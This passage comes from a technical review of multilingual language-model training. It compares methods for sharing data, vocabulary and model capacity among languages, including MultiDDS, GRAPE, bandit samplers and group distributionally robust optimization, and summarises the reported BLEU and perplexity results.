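| Group then Scale | 17.7 | 13.7 |

With experts, perplexity was on average 2.9 lower than after further training without them in the 80 languages with Latin script, but only 0.7 lower in the others. Perplexity exaggerates this difference, probably because BLOOM's tokenizer splits unfamiliar scripts into small, easily predicted pieces, which keeps perplexity low and leaves less room for it to fall. In the 18-language experiment, six experts lowered perplexity by 4.1 in German and only 0.5 in Thai, but these were reductions of 15 and 11 percent. The experts improved scores on reasoning and comprehension benchmarks by a point or less in most cases.

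Experts also make it easier to add languages later. Li and colleagues added Belarusian, Malayalam, Marathi and Serbian to models that already covered 18 languages. In an ordinary model, perplexity on the earlier low-resource languages rose from 5.4 to 7.3. In the model with experts, where they copied the most suitable expert and trained only the copy and the router, perplexity on those languages rose from 4.8 to 5.4. The model with experts also had slightly lower perplexity on the four new languages.

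### What new text can do

The largest improvement in the 128-language experiment came from training on more text. BLOOM's original training data lacked many of these languages, and further training cut the smaller model's mean perplexity from 154.4 to 20.7 before any experts were added. In Breton, one of the missing languages, perplexity fell from 261.7 to 40.2 with further training, and then to 31.4 with experts. Reweighting BLOOM's original data could not have done the same for Breton, because that data contained none.

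These figures probably overstate the general benefit, since the test text came from the same corpus as the new training text and would have resembled it in style and subject. The original model is also a weak starting point, and a language that already had some good text would gain less. The experiment used text that others had collected from the web, but for many languages someone would first have to write, record or digitise the text.

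### Dividing the vocabulary, the parameters and the effort

Those who favour worst-group objectives can reply that, even if poor design causes most of the gap, changing the data, tokenizer or architecture still requires a rule for dividing limited money, parameters and vocabulary among languages.

Serval built a tokenizer for French and English with the same vocabulary size as Mistral's Tekken. It needs 13 percent fewer tokens than Tekken for French news, but 30 percent more for Spanish and 38 percent more for German. Serval also trained a series of small tokenizers that differed only in how much of their training text was French. Raising the French share from zero to 25 percent cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further to 75 percent reduced the French token count by only another 2.3 percent and increased the English count by 3.8 percent.

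The aggregation rules give different results for the last step. An equal mean would reject it because it raises the total number of tokens for the two languages. Max-min would accept it because French would still need more tokens than English afterwards. Better engineering can improve the options, but developers still have to choose which rule to use.

Changing the architecture leaves similar choices to be made. Li and colleagues still sample languages by temperature, with τ = 3.33. They put roughly equal numbers of languages in each group and don't give more experts to the groups on which the model performs poorly.

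Giving absolute priority to the worst-served language can also be wasteful in a tokenizer, much as Harsanyi argued for medicine. Parity-Aware BPE may keep choosing a language that has almost no useful merges left. Foroutan and colleagues offer a version that limits how many of the most recent 100 merges any language can receive, to about seven when there are 30 languages. With 60 languages, only 59 percent of the strict rule's vocabulary appeared in the test text. The limit raised this to 70 percent and cut the average sentence from 47.2 to 45.9 tokens, but it also raised the Gini coefficient from 0.083 to 0.101.

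## Choosing training data by the risk of the worst-performing languages

Parity-Aware BPE can keep favouring a language that has few useful merges left. Sampling more text from the worst-performing language can fail in a similar way, because the model may already have learned most of what a small corpus contains. Text in a related language, such as Russian for Belarusian, might then help more than repeating the same corpus.

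MultiDDS, a method by Wang and colleagues, learns how often to sample each language during training. At intervals, it estimates how much a training step on each language would lower the risk on the development sets, then samples the more helpful languages more often. The developer chooses how to combine the development-set risks, so the method can serve either an average or a worst-group objective.

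### Two nested problems

MultiDDS has two sets of parameters: θ, the parameters of the translation model, and ψ, which has one number for each language. A softmax function turns ψ into the sampling distribution:

P(i) = e^(ψᵢ) / (e^(ψ₁) + … + e^(ψₙ))

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1 for any values of ψᵢ, so the program can raise or lower each ψᵢ freely. Adding 0.69 to ψᵢ doubles the probability of language i relative to that of every other language.

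With Rᵢ for the training risk on language i and J for the combined dev risk, the aim is to find

ψ* = the ψ that minimises J(θ*(ψ)), where

θ*(ψ) = the θ that minimises P(1)R₁(θ) + … + P(n)Rₙ(θ)

The second line is ordinary training with a given sampling distribution. The first line selects the distribution whose trained model has the lowest combined dev risk. Solving this exactly would require a complete training run for every candidate distribution, so MultiDDS alternates between training the model and adjusting ψ.

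The approach comes from *Optimizing Data Usage via Differentiable Rewards* (2019), which introduced Differentiable Data Selection (DDS). The multilingual version of DDS picks training examples from several languages to improve translation from a single low-resource language, and uses only that language's dev set. MultiDDS combines the dev sets of all languages and scores whole languages instead of individual examples, which takes less compute.

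### The reward and the update

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the training loss on language i and g the gradient of the combined dev risk. As with transfer between two languages, a training step on language i lowers the dev risk if the gradients point in broadly similar directions, so MultiDDS gives each language a reward equal to the cosine of the angle between them:

r(i) = gᵢ·g / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g‖)

The reward is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if training on language i would raise the dev risk.

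The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the sampling distribution in proportion to data size.
2. Train the model for a number of steps on data drawn from this distribution.
3. For each language, draw a training batch, compute its gradient and take a trial step.
4. After each trial step, draw a batch from every dev set, compute the combined dev gradient and calculate the reward.
5. Update ψ and return to step 2.

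The update uses REINFORCE, a standard rule in reinforcement learning that makes choices with higher rewards more probable. MultiDDS applies it to all languages at once. With a step size η, ψ moves by

η × [r(1) ∇log P(1) + … + r(n) ∇log P(n)]

For a softmax, this expression simplifies. The change in ψⱼ is

η × [r(j) − P(j) × (r(1) + … + r(n))]

ψⱼ therefore rises whenever language j's share of the sampling is smaller than its share of the total reward. If the rewards were positive and stayed constant, the sampling distribution would settle in proportion to them. In practice they change as the model learns.

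The program measures the rewards of all languages at every update, including those it rarely samples, so it can raise the sampling rate of a neglected language. But the number of gradients grows with the square of the number of languages. Eight languages need 8 training gradients and 64 dev gradients per update, while 100 languages would need 10,100 gradients in total. Wang and colleagues limit the extra computation by updating ψ only occasionally. In their experiments, training a model to translate into English took about 20 hours with MultiDDS and 19 without it.

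### How the aggregation rule changes the mixture

Suppose a model serves three languages, two of them closely related. The gradient is (1, 0) for each of the related languages and (0.6, 0.8) for the third. Each language's gradient is the same on its training data as on its dev data. The third language has the highest dev risk.

| Aggregation rule | Reward, each related language | Reward, third language | Eventual share, each related language | Eventual share, third language |
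|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | 0.96 | 0.81 | 35% | 30% |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 1.00 | 27% | 45% |

Under the equal mean, the combined dev gradient points mostly toward the two related languages, so the program samples the third language least, even though the model performs worst on it. Under the maximum, only the third language's dev set counts, and the program samples that language most. Together, the related languages still get more than half of the training because their data also lowers the third language's risk.

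The lengths of the gradients can also change the result. If the third language's dev gradient were five times as long, the equal mean would give the related languages a reward of 0.78 and the third language 0.97. The third language would dominate the combined gradient even though the developer had weighted all languages equally.

Wang and colleagues' stabilised version, MultiDDS-S, avoids this by comparing each training gradient with each dev set's gradient separately and averaging the cosines:

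r(i) = [cos(gᵢ, dev gradient of language 1) + … + cos(gᵢ, dev gradient of language n)] / n

In the example, the rewards are now 0.87 and 0.73 however long the dev gradients are. But a language whose dev risk could fall steeply now counts no more than one whose dev risk can hardly fall. MultiDDS-S therefore no longer minimises the mean dev risk exactly, though its reward fluctuates less. When Wang and colleagues trained models to translate into English with four random seeds, the average BLEU score had a mean of 26.94 and a variance of 0.02 with MultiDDS-S, compared with 26.85 and 0.04 with MultiDDS.

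### Results on translated TED talks

Wang and colleagues used transcripts of TED talks and chose two sets of eight languages. The Related set pairs each of four languages with a relative that has more data: Azerbaijani with Turkish, Belarusian with Russian, Galician with Portuguese, and Slovak with Czech. The Diverse set contains Bosnian, Marathi, Hindi, Macedonian, Greek, Bulgarian, French and Korean. For each set, they trained one model to translate into English and another to translate out of it. The models were small, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers.

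| Average BLEU | Into English, Related | Into English, Diverse | Out of English, Related | Out of English, Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 22.63 | 24.81 | 15.54 | 16.86 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 5 | 24.00 | 26.01 | 16.61 | 17.94 |
| Proportional sampling | 24.88 | 26.68 | 15.49 | 16.79 |
| MultiDDS | 25.26 | 26.65 | 17.17 | 18.40 |
| MultiDDS-S | 25.52 | 27.00 | 17.32 | 18.24 |

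Proportional sampling was the best fixed method for translation into English and the worst for translation out of English. MultiDDS-S beat the best of the three fixed methods by 0.30 to 0.71 points in every column, and it doesn't require tuning τ. However, Wang and colleagues tried only three values of τ, so a better-tuned fixed distribution might have closed part of the gap.

The averages combine gains and losses. These are the scores for translation into English on the Diverse set:

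| Language | Training pairs | Proportional | MultiDDS-S | Difference | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 5,640 | 23.43 | 25.34 | +1.91 | Yes |
| Marathi | 9,840 | 10.10 | 10.57 | +0.47 | No |
| Hindi | 18,790 | 22.01 | 22.93 | +0.92 | Yes |
| Macedonian | 25,330 | 31.06 | 32.05 | +0.99 | Yes |
| Greek | 134,000 | 35.62 | 35.27 | −0.35 | Yes |
| Bulgarian | 174,000 | 36.41 | 35.77 | −0.64 | Yes |
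| French | 192,000 | 37.91 | 37.30 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Korean | 205,000 | 16.91 | 16.81 | −0.10 | No |

The four languages with the least data improved, and the four with the most got slightly worse. The three significant losses are in the languages where the model performed best, but the largest gain is in Bosnian, where it already performed better than in Marathi, Korean or Hindi. An average objective can favour this trade-off, since it rewards gains wherever they are easiest to make.

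MultiDDS-S did not consistently raise the lowest score. In translation into English, it raised the lowest score from 11.20 to 12.20 in the Related set (Azerbaijani) and from 10.10 to 10.57 in the Diverse set (Marathi). In translation out of English, both languages scored slightly lower than under temperature sampling with τ = 5 (6.59 against 6.66 for Azerbaijani and 4.76 against 4.93 for Marathi), though neither difference was significant.

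How much the best-served languages lose with MultiDDS-S depends on which method it is compared with. In translation from English, French scored 29.60 with MultiDDS-S, 29.74 at τ = 5 and 33.51 with proportional sampling. But proportional sampling was far worse for Bosnian, at 6.93 against 14.02.

### Switching to the four worst languages

The results so far used the mean over all eight languages as the dev objective. Wang and colleagues also tested whether changing this objective would change which languages improved. They trained on the Diverse set with the usual objective for the first 10 of 40 passes through the data, then continued with one of three objectives. Regular kept the mean over all eight languages, Low used only the four with the worst dev perplexity, and High used only the four with the best.

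| Average BLEU | Best fixed method | Regular | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 26.68 | 27.00 | 26.97 | 27.08 |
| Out of English | 17.94 | 18.24 | 17.95 | 18.55 |

Focusing on the worst four languages barely changed the average for translation into English. Out of English, it lowered the average by 0.29 points, which cancelled the gain over temperature sampling. High had the best average in both directions, although it left out half of the dev sets. This could happen if the languages that the model already handles well are easier to improve, or if their data also helps the others.

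Variation between random seeds could explain most of these differences. For MultiDDS-S, a variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14 points for one run, or 0.2 for the difference between two runs. Into English, the differences between Regular and the other two versions, Low and High, are well within that range. Out of English, Low and High each differ from Regular by about one and a half standard deviations, which is weak evidence of an effect. They differ from each other by 0.60 points, or about three standard deviations, which is harder to attribute to chance. This assumes that Low and High vary between seeds as much as Regular does, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

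For a worst-group objective, it matters more which languages gained. Wang and colleagues plot each language's BLEU under Low and High relative to Regular, ordering the languages by dev perplexity. Low generally did better on the languages with high perplexity, and High did best on those with low perplexity. The pattern was most consistent for translation out of English. They do not list the scores behind the plot or test the differences for significance, so the experiment is better evidence of a general tendency than of any particular gain.

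### Korean, a high-resource language with a low score

Korean shows why the choice of dev objective can matter. It scores badly despite having the most data, and raising τ reduces its share of training. Its score for translation into English fell from 16.91 under proportional sampling to 16.00 at τ = 5 and 15.03 under uniform sampling.

The usual version of MultiDDS also reduced Korean's share, more than any other language's. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because Korean is so different from the others, which would match the three-language example, where the equal mean gives the outlier the lowest reward. But Korean also started with the largest share, 27 percent, and if all eight languages had earned similar rewards, each would have moved towards 12.5 percent. The reduction alone therefore does not show that MultiDDS reduced Korean's share because it is an outlier.

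Korean did better under Low than under Regular, so a rule based on dev results can help a poorly served language that a rule based on data size would miss. This is the clearest advantage of Low, although the evidence is one language and a difference shown in a plot.

### The limits of the experiment

Low is a mild worst-group objective because it averages over four of the eight languages. A developer who cared only about Marathi would have to use the maximum, which Wang and colleagues did not try. Low also changed only which data the model was trained on. The model still minimised a weighted mean of the training risks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is trained directly to minimise the highest loss.

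The ranking by perplexity is another weakness, because perplexities of different languages are not directly comparable. The problem is greater in translation out of English, where the model predicts text in eight languages, than into English, where it always predicts English. Low and High also had their most consistent effects in translation out of English.

An earlier method avoids ranking languages by raw scores. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) compares each language pair's validation BLEU, s, with the score b that a model trained on that pair alone would reach. It then samples the pair in proportion to

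1 / (min(1, s/b)^α + ε)

where α controls how strongly the method favours pairs that fall short, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With α = 2, a pair that reaches half of its baseline gets about four times the weight of one that matches it. A pair with a low score gets no extra weight if its baseline is equally low. The developer needs an approximate baseline for every pair, however, which becomes expensive with many languages.

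The results may also not carry over to larger systems, because the experiments used only eight languages and small models. Later researchers tested other learned samplers on the same data and on many more languages. Zhou and colleagues also reran MultiDDS with stronger training.

### When gradients mislead

*Uncertainty-Aware Balancing for Multilingual and Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation Training* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in which the cosine reward performed poorly. When MultiDDS-S balanced four kinds of text for English–German translation (news, medical documents, software strings and translations of the Quran), it raised the share of Quran text to more than 40 percent. Its average score across the four was 36.42 BLEU, lower than the 36.92 of temperature sampling with τ = 5.

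The Quran text is very uniform, so its training gradient closely matched the gradient of its own dev set. This one match raised its average cosine, although its data was almost useless for the other three dev sets. A model trained only on Quran text scored no more than 0.22 BLEU on any of them, while one trained only on news scored between 12.76 and 24.95. A language with a small, repetitive corpus could distort the reward in the same way. A worst-group dev objective might limit this, because that language's dev set would count only while its results were among the worst, but Wu and colleagues did not test this objective.

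The way a method measures similarity can also favour a language unlike the others. *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) first trained a small model to choose sampling weights for English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Like MultiDDS, it rewards a source of text when its gradient aligns with the sum of all sources' gradients, but it measures alignment with the dot product instead of the cosine, so a longer gradient earns a higher reward. This may explain why Basque's weight tended to grow, even though Basque is unrelated to the other five languages, while MultiDDS reduced the share of Korean.

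In the same experiments, the weights of some languages dropped to almost zero early in training and did not recover, because the model no longer saw enough of their text. Lacunza and colleagues multiply each weight by an exponential of its reward, so a constant difference in reward makes the ratio between two weights grow without limit. Constant, positive rewards do not have this effect under the MultiDDS update. Lacunza and colleagues fixed the problem by sampling every source at least 2 percent of the time, which also protects languages from an unreliable reward.

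Conflict between languages may be less common in larger models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters on English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic, and found that the cosine between two languages' gradients rarely fell below −0.1. Most cosine rewards would then be positive or close to zero, and the sampler would mainly rank data by how much it helps. But even a cosine of −0.1 can matter to a language with little weight, as in the earlier example with shares of 90, 9 and 1 percent.

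### Learned sampling against fixed sampling

Two groups tested other samplers on Wang and colleagues' TED data in 2021. Wu and colleagues' method, MultiUAT, replaces the cosine reward with the model's uncertainty on each dev set. It estimates this uncertainty by running the model 30 times on the same dev batch with different random parts switched off, then samples the languages with high uncertainty more often. It does not consider whether data in one language helps another.

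In *Bandits Don't Follow Rules*, Kreutzer, Vilar and Sokolov (2021) chose which language to train on using a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the resulting rewards. The reward for picking a language is the relative fall in loss after a training step on it, measured on a dev batch drawn equally from all languages. Computing the reward requires only an extra evaluation of the model, not additional gradients.

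| Diverse set, into English | Method | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Proportional sampling | 26.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | MultiDDS-S | 27.00 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Proportional sampling | 26.85 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Bandit | 26.30 |
| Wu and colleagues | MultiUAT, six versions | 27.71 to 27.83 |

In Kreutzer and colleagues' own implementation, proportional sampling came within 0.15 points of MultiDDS-S. The difference between two implementations of this baseline is therefore at least half as large as the advantage Wang and colleagues reported for MultiDDS-S over it. Wu and colleagues copied the scores for the fixed methods and MultiDDS-S from Wang and colleagues, so part of MultiUAT's lead could also come from differences in training.

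The bandit had a lower average score than proportional sampling but a higher minimum. Marathi rose from 9.73 to 10.41 and Bosnian from 22.00 to 23.88, while Greek fell from 36.27 to 34.10 and French from 38.29 to 36.81. The bandit was better by the max-min criterion, even though its dev objective weighted all languages equally.

MultiUAT's results also suggest that learned samplers may succeed partly because they change the distribution gradually, not just because they find a better one. In translation out of English on the Diverse set, its sampling moved from proportional to roughly uniform, and its versions scored at least 19.57. Uniform sampling from the start scored only 16.86 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Unless differences in training explain the gap, the gradual change must have helped, as it did when other researchers raised τ from 1 to 5 during training. A developer could set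 such a schedule in advance without using dev sets.

With 99 languages, fixed sampling did better than the bandit. Kreutzer and colleagues trained on OPUS-100, a collection with up to a million sentence pairs per language:

| Average BLEU | Into English, all | Into English, least data | Out of English, all | Out of English, least data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 28.07 | 29.70 | 19.39 | 18.84 |
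| Uniform | 29.06 | 31.55 | 22.07 | 23.68 |
| τ = 5 | 30.15 | 32.72 | 22.35 | 23.81 |
| Bandit | 29.53 | 31.64 | 20.30 | 21.77 |

Temperature sampling was best in every column, including for the languages with the least data. The bandit's choices were hard to interpret. When translating into English, it used 11 percent of its training steps on Dutch and less than 0.5 percent on each of more than half of the languages, yet the languages it rarely chose did not score noticeably low. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that differences in subject matter interfered, because much of the text in low-resource languages is technical or religious. These results come from a bandit and an equal mean, so they are only indirect evidence about MultiDDS with a worst-group objective, but they show that a learned sampler may not beat a simple fixed one as the number of languages grows.

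### Prioritising the languages that improve most slowly

Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) developed GRAPE, the most direct successor to the Low experiment, for pretraining language models. It keeps separate weights for the languages it trains on and the target languages it is meant to improve. A target language gains weight when its validation loss falls slowly, and a training language gains weight when its gradient would reduce the losses of the heavily weighted targets.

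GRAPE measures progress as the relative fall in loss after a training step:

(loss before − loss after) / loss before

Suppose one language's loss falls from 4.00 to 3.90 (2.5 percent) and another's from 2.00 to 1.98 (1 percent). GRAPE gives priority to the second language because its loss fell by a smaller percentage, whereas Low or the maximum would choose the first because its loss is higher. GRAPE therefore avoids favouring languages whose losses are always high. But a language can improve slowly because the model has already learned it well or cannot learn more from the available data, and GRAPE may then give it weight that would be more useful elsewhere.

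Fan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian, with Turkish, Danish, Catalan, Polish, Romanian, Portuguese, Dutch and Ukrainian as the target languages. They compared GRAPE with uniform sampling and with DoGE, the method that XDoGE extends. DoGE gave all eight targets equal weight. GRAPE had the lowest test loss in every target language, and the researchers report that it sped up learning by at least 60 percent. DoGE was not competitive, although it had worked well with a single target language.

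The weights also show how data in one language can help a model learn another. When Ukrainian and Romanian had high priority early in training, GRAPE sampled more Russian and Italian. Turkish kept a high weight because it has no close relative among the six training languages, and GRAPE sampled more German and French in response.

This is better evidence for a worst-group dev objective than the Low experiment, because every target language did better than with an average objective. But GRAPE also divides each target's gradient by its loss, so it differs from DoGE in two ways. In separate experiments on English text, GRAPE without this division still beat DoGE on all 12 task combinations, which suggests that the changing priorities account for much of the gain. Fan and colleagues did not compare GRAPE with carefully tuned fixed weights, and they measured only loss in the multilingual experiment.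 Their targets include Polish, Portuguese and Dutch, which are low-resource only in that the experiment left them out of the training data.

### Sampling by training loss

Some samplers use each language's training loss instead of a dev set. This removes the need for held-out data, but a model can reach a low training loss on a small corpus by memorising it.

De Lhoneux, Zhang and Søgaard (2022), in *Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing with Worst-Case Aware Automated Curriculum Learning*, trained models to identify the grammatical relations between words in 13 languages, then tested them on 30 others. With probability φ, their method trains on the language with the highest loss among recent batches. Otherwise, it picks a language at random, with probability proportional to its loss. Setting φ to 1 gives a pure worst-group rule.

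| Average score on 30 unseen languages | Best fixed sampling | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| XLM-R | 41.9 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

The best version of the method beat fixed sampling significantly with both models, but the value of φ made little difference. Favouring languages with high losses seems to have helped, but giving absolute priority to the worst one had no clear further benefit. Breton and Swiss German consistently improved, while Belarusian, which had the highest score of the test languages under fixed sampling, always got worse. The researchers also expected the largest gains when one training language was very different from the rest. When they added Basque to a set of Romance languages, the method beat fixed sampling by 1.5 points, but when they added Arabic, it did so by only 0.2.

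In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to realignment, which trains a model to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. Their bandit samples languages with a high realignment loss more often and also samples those it has rarely chosen. They then trained the models on labelled English examples and tested them in 65 languages.

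With XLM-R, the bandit raised the average score by about 0.65 points over uniform sampling and did better in 64.2 percent of comparisons across tasks, languages and seeds. Most of the gain came from low-resource languages missing from XLM-R's original training data, whose average rose from 53.13 to 54.54. The average for low-resource languages in that data fell from 55.88 to 55.65. High-resource languages were almost unchanged, at 75.03 and 75.02. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the bandit did better in only 51.0 percent of comparisons, and a fixed selection of 40 typologically diverse languages had a higher average.

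A high loss does not by itself mean that more data in the same language will help. In speech recognition, *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization* (2026) argues that a recording's usefulness depends on how its language and sound relate to the rest of the data, as well as on the amount of data and the loss. MultiDDS and GRAPE partly account for these relationships by checking whether data in one language would lower the loss in another, which requires computing more gradients.

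## Training directly against the language with the highest loss

MultiDDS and GRAPE use gradients to estimate which languages' data would help the worst-performing languages. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is simpler. It trains a model to minimise the highest loss among predefined groups, such as languages. It requires a language label for each training example, but no dev set or estimate of how the languages affect one another.

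### A game between the model and an adversary

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the version of group DRO on which later multilingual studies build. With Rᵢ for the risk on language i, the aim is

min over θ, max over q, of q₁R₁(θ) + … + qₙRₙ(θ)

where the weights q are never negative and add up to 1. This describes a game. The model chooses its parameters θ to make the weighted mean small, and an adversary chooses the weights to make it large. The adversary's best reply to any model is to put all the weight on the language with the highest risk, so the model is in effect minimising the maximum.

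An adversary that did this at every step could make training unstable, because the worst language may change from one batch to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore move the weights gradually. They multiply each weight by an exponential of the language's current loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1:

qᵢ ← qᵢ e^(ηRᵢ) / (q₁e^(ηR₁) + … + qₙe^(ηRₙ))

The step size η controls how fast the language weights change. After each weight update, the model takes a gradient step in which each language's loss counts in proportion to its weight.

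Suppose three languages start with equal weights and have losses of 2, 2 and 3, and η is 0.1. After one update, the third language has 36 percent of the weight. If the losses stayed the same, it would have 58 percent after ten updates and 99 percent after fifty. Normally the extra weight lowers the third language's loss, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal. But if its loss cannot fall, its weight keeps growing and the weights of the other two languages keep shrinking.

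The method takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is convex, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

### When the model memorises a small corpus

Group DRO weights languages by their training loss, so if a model memorises a language's small corpus, the method stops giving that language weight, however badly the model does on new text.

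Sagawa and colleagues showed the problem on English sentence pairs, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so models tend to rely on those words and fail on pairs that break the pattern. The researchers defined six groups by the correct answer and whether such words were present. When they trained until the model fitted the training data almost perfectly, group DRO reached 66.4 percent accuracy on the worst group, hardly better than the 65.7 percent of ordinary training. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7 percent and ordinary training 66.0 percent. Average accuracy was 81.4 percent with group DRO and 82.8 percent with ordinary training.

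A variant of this method adds C/√nᵢ to each group's loss, where nᵢ is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. The amount added is ten times larger for a group of 100 examples than for a group of 10,000, to compensate for the smaller group's greater risk of overfitting. On a test with photographs of birds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

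In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) also protect against unrepresentative samples, by replacing each group's loss with the highest loss that limited changes to its data could produce. This method might suit languages with little text, but they tested it on financial data.

Sampling the groups equally is a simpler alternative to group DRO. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs, it reached only 64.8 percent accuracy on the worst group, less than ordinary training. On two image datasets it came much closer to group DRO, with 88.0 percent against 91.4 on one and 83.3 against 88.9 on the other. These results cover only one set of fixed weights, so they do not show that group DRO would beat weights tuned for worst-group accuracy.

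### Averaging over the worst fraction

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) use a milder rule in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the training data. The adversary can give a group a weight of at most 1/α times its share of the data, so with α = 0.2 no group can count for more than five times its share.

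To set the weights, the program sorts the groups by their average loss so far. Starting with the worst, it gives each group the maximum allowed weight until the weights add up to 1. In the example with shares of 90, 9 and 1 percent, if the smallest language has the highest loss, the largest has the lowest, and α = 0.2, then the smallest gets 5 percent of the weight, the middle one 45 percent, and the largest the remaining 50 percent. Under group DRO, the smallest could eventually get all the weight. If all languages have equal shares, the objective becomes the mean loss of the k worst languages.

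Oren and colleagues used a program to find ten topics in English text and treated each topic as a group. A model trained only on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, while one trained on a mixture of 10 percent reviews and 90 percent news had a perplexity of 43. Their method lowered the mixture-trained model's perplexity by 5.5 points, half the difference, without using the fact that the test would consist of reviews.

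The method needed sensibly defined groups. When the researchers let the adversary choose individual sentences instead, perplexity rose above 80 because the worst sentences were often garbled. Training also became unstable for small α, so they kept α at 0.2 or above and gave every topic at least a tenth of its normal weight.

### Limiting the adversary with a χ² ball

Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, applied these ideas to translation, treating each language pair as a group. They object that group DRO ignores every loss except the highest. Suppose an uneven model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three languages, and an even model has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO picks the even model because its highest loss is lower, although its loss is only 0.1 lower on the third language and 0.9 higher on each of the other two. Zhou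 and colleagues consider the uneven model clearly better in most practical cases. Someone who gave the worst-served language absolute priority would disagree, but Harsanyi objected to this kind of exchange.

They say the worst-fraction rule has the same fault. In this example, with equal shares of data, the rule picks the even model only if α is below about 0.37. The average loss over the two worst languages is 0.6 for the uneven model and 1.0 for the even one.

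Zhou and colleagues' solution is to keep the adversary's weights close to p, the languages' shares of the training data. They measure the distance with the χ²-divergence:

χ²(q, p) = ½ [p₁(q₁/p₁ − 1)² + … + pₙ(qₙ/pₙ − 1)²]

The adversary may choose any weights for which this is at most ρ. These weights form a "ball" of radius ρ around p. At ρ = 0, training minimises the ordinary data-weighted mean loss, and a large enough ρ gives group DRO.

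With equal shares and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the weight of the uneven model's worst language from 0.333 to 0.544, which leaves 0.228 for each of the others. The resulting loss is

0.228 × 0.1 + 0.228 × 0.1 + 0.544 × 1.1 = 0.64

The even model's loss is 1.0 under any weights, so the rule now selects the uneven model. With ρ above about 0.72, it would select the even model again. A developer therefore still has to decide how much priority to give the worst languages when choosing ρ.

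### Resampling instead of reweighting gradients

The usual algorithms for such games adjust the weights at every training step. If the program draws its batches from the original data, it has to multiply each example's gradient by qᵢ/pᵢ to apply the new weights. A language with 1 percent of the data and 20 percent of the weight would have its gradients multiplied by 20. This would be much like raising the learning rate for that language's batches, and Transformers, the networks used for most translation, are very sensitive to the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues found that this approach worked poorly. Drawing each batch according to the latest weights would avoid the multiplication, but it is awkward because training software usually plans a whole pass through the data in advance.

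Their alternative is iterated best response, in which each player in turn gives its best reply to the other's current choice. Combined with the χ² ball, they call it χ-IBR:

1. Draw a new training set in which each language's share equals its current weight.
2. Train on it for one pass in the ordinary way, and keep a running average of the loss in each language.
3. Subtract a baseline loss from each average, since a high loss may only mean that a language is hard to predict.
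4. Find the weights in the ball that give the highest weighted mean, and return to step 1.

With vᵢ for the loss after subtraction, the weights in step 4 are proportional to

pᵢ × max(0, vᵢ − c)

The program searches for the value of c that puts the weights on the edge of the ball. In the uneven model above, c is about −0.62. A language whose loss is below c gets no weight during the next pass.

A language with 20 percent of the weight now appears in 20 percent of the training set, and each of its examples has an ordinary gradient. The method doesn't work for plain group DRO, which would train on only one language in each pass.

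### Results for German, French, Tamil and Turkish

Zhou and colleagues trained translation models on data from the WMT shared tasks, a series of translation competitions. The data had 2.5 million sentence pairs for German, 1.8 million for French, 513,000 for Tamil and 196,000 for Turkish. They used baseline losses with all the group-based methods. The table gives BLEU scores for translation out of English.

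| Method | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 23.82 | 33.09 | 9.28 | 13.29 | 19.87 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 5 | 22.67 | 32.36 | 10.04 | 16.09 | 20.29 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 100 | 22.02 | 31.65 | 10.41 | 16.44 | 20.13 |
| MultiDDS | 22.99 | 31.55 | 10.09 | 14.51 | 19.79 |
| Group DRO | 20.81 | 29.43 | 10.29 | 15.52 | 19.01 |
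| Worst fraction | 22.81 | 32.44 | 9.68 | 14.33 | 19.82 |
| χ² ball, updated at every step | 23.10 | 32.30 | 9.87 | 14.70 | 19.99 |
| χ-IBR | 23.45 | 33.16 | 10.73 | 15.53 | 20.72 |

Compared with proportional sampling, group DRO raised Tamil by 1.01 points and Turkish by 2.23, but lowered German by 3.01 and French by 3.66. Temperature sampling at τ = 100, a simple fixed rule that samples languages almost uniformly, did better than group DRO in all four languages. Improving Tamil and Turkish therefore did not require losses in German and French as large as group DRO's.

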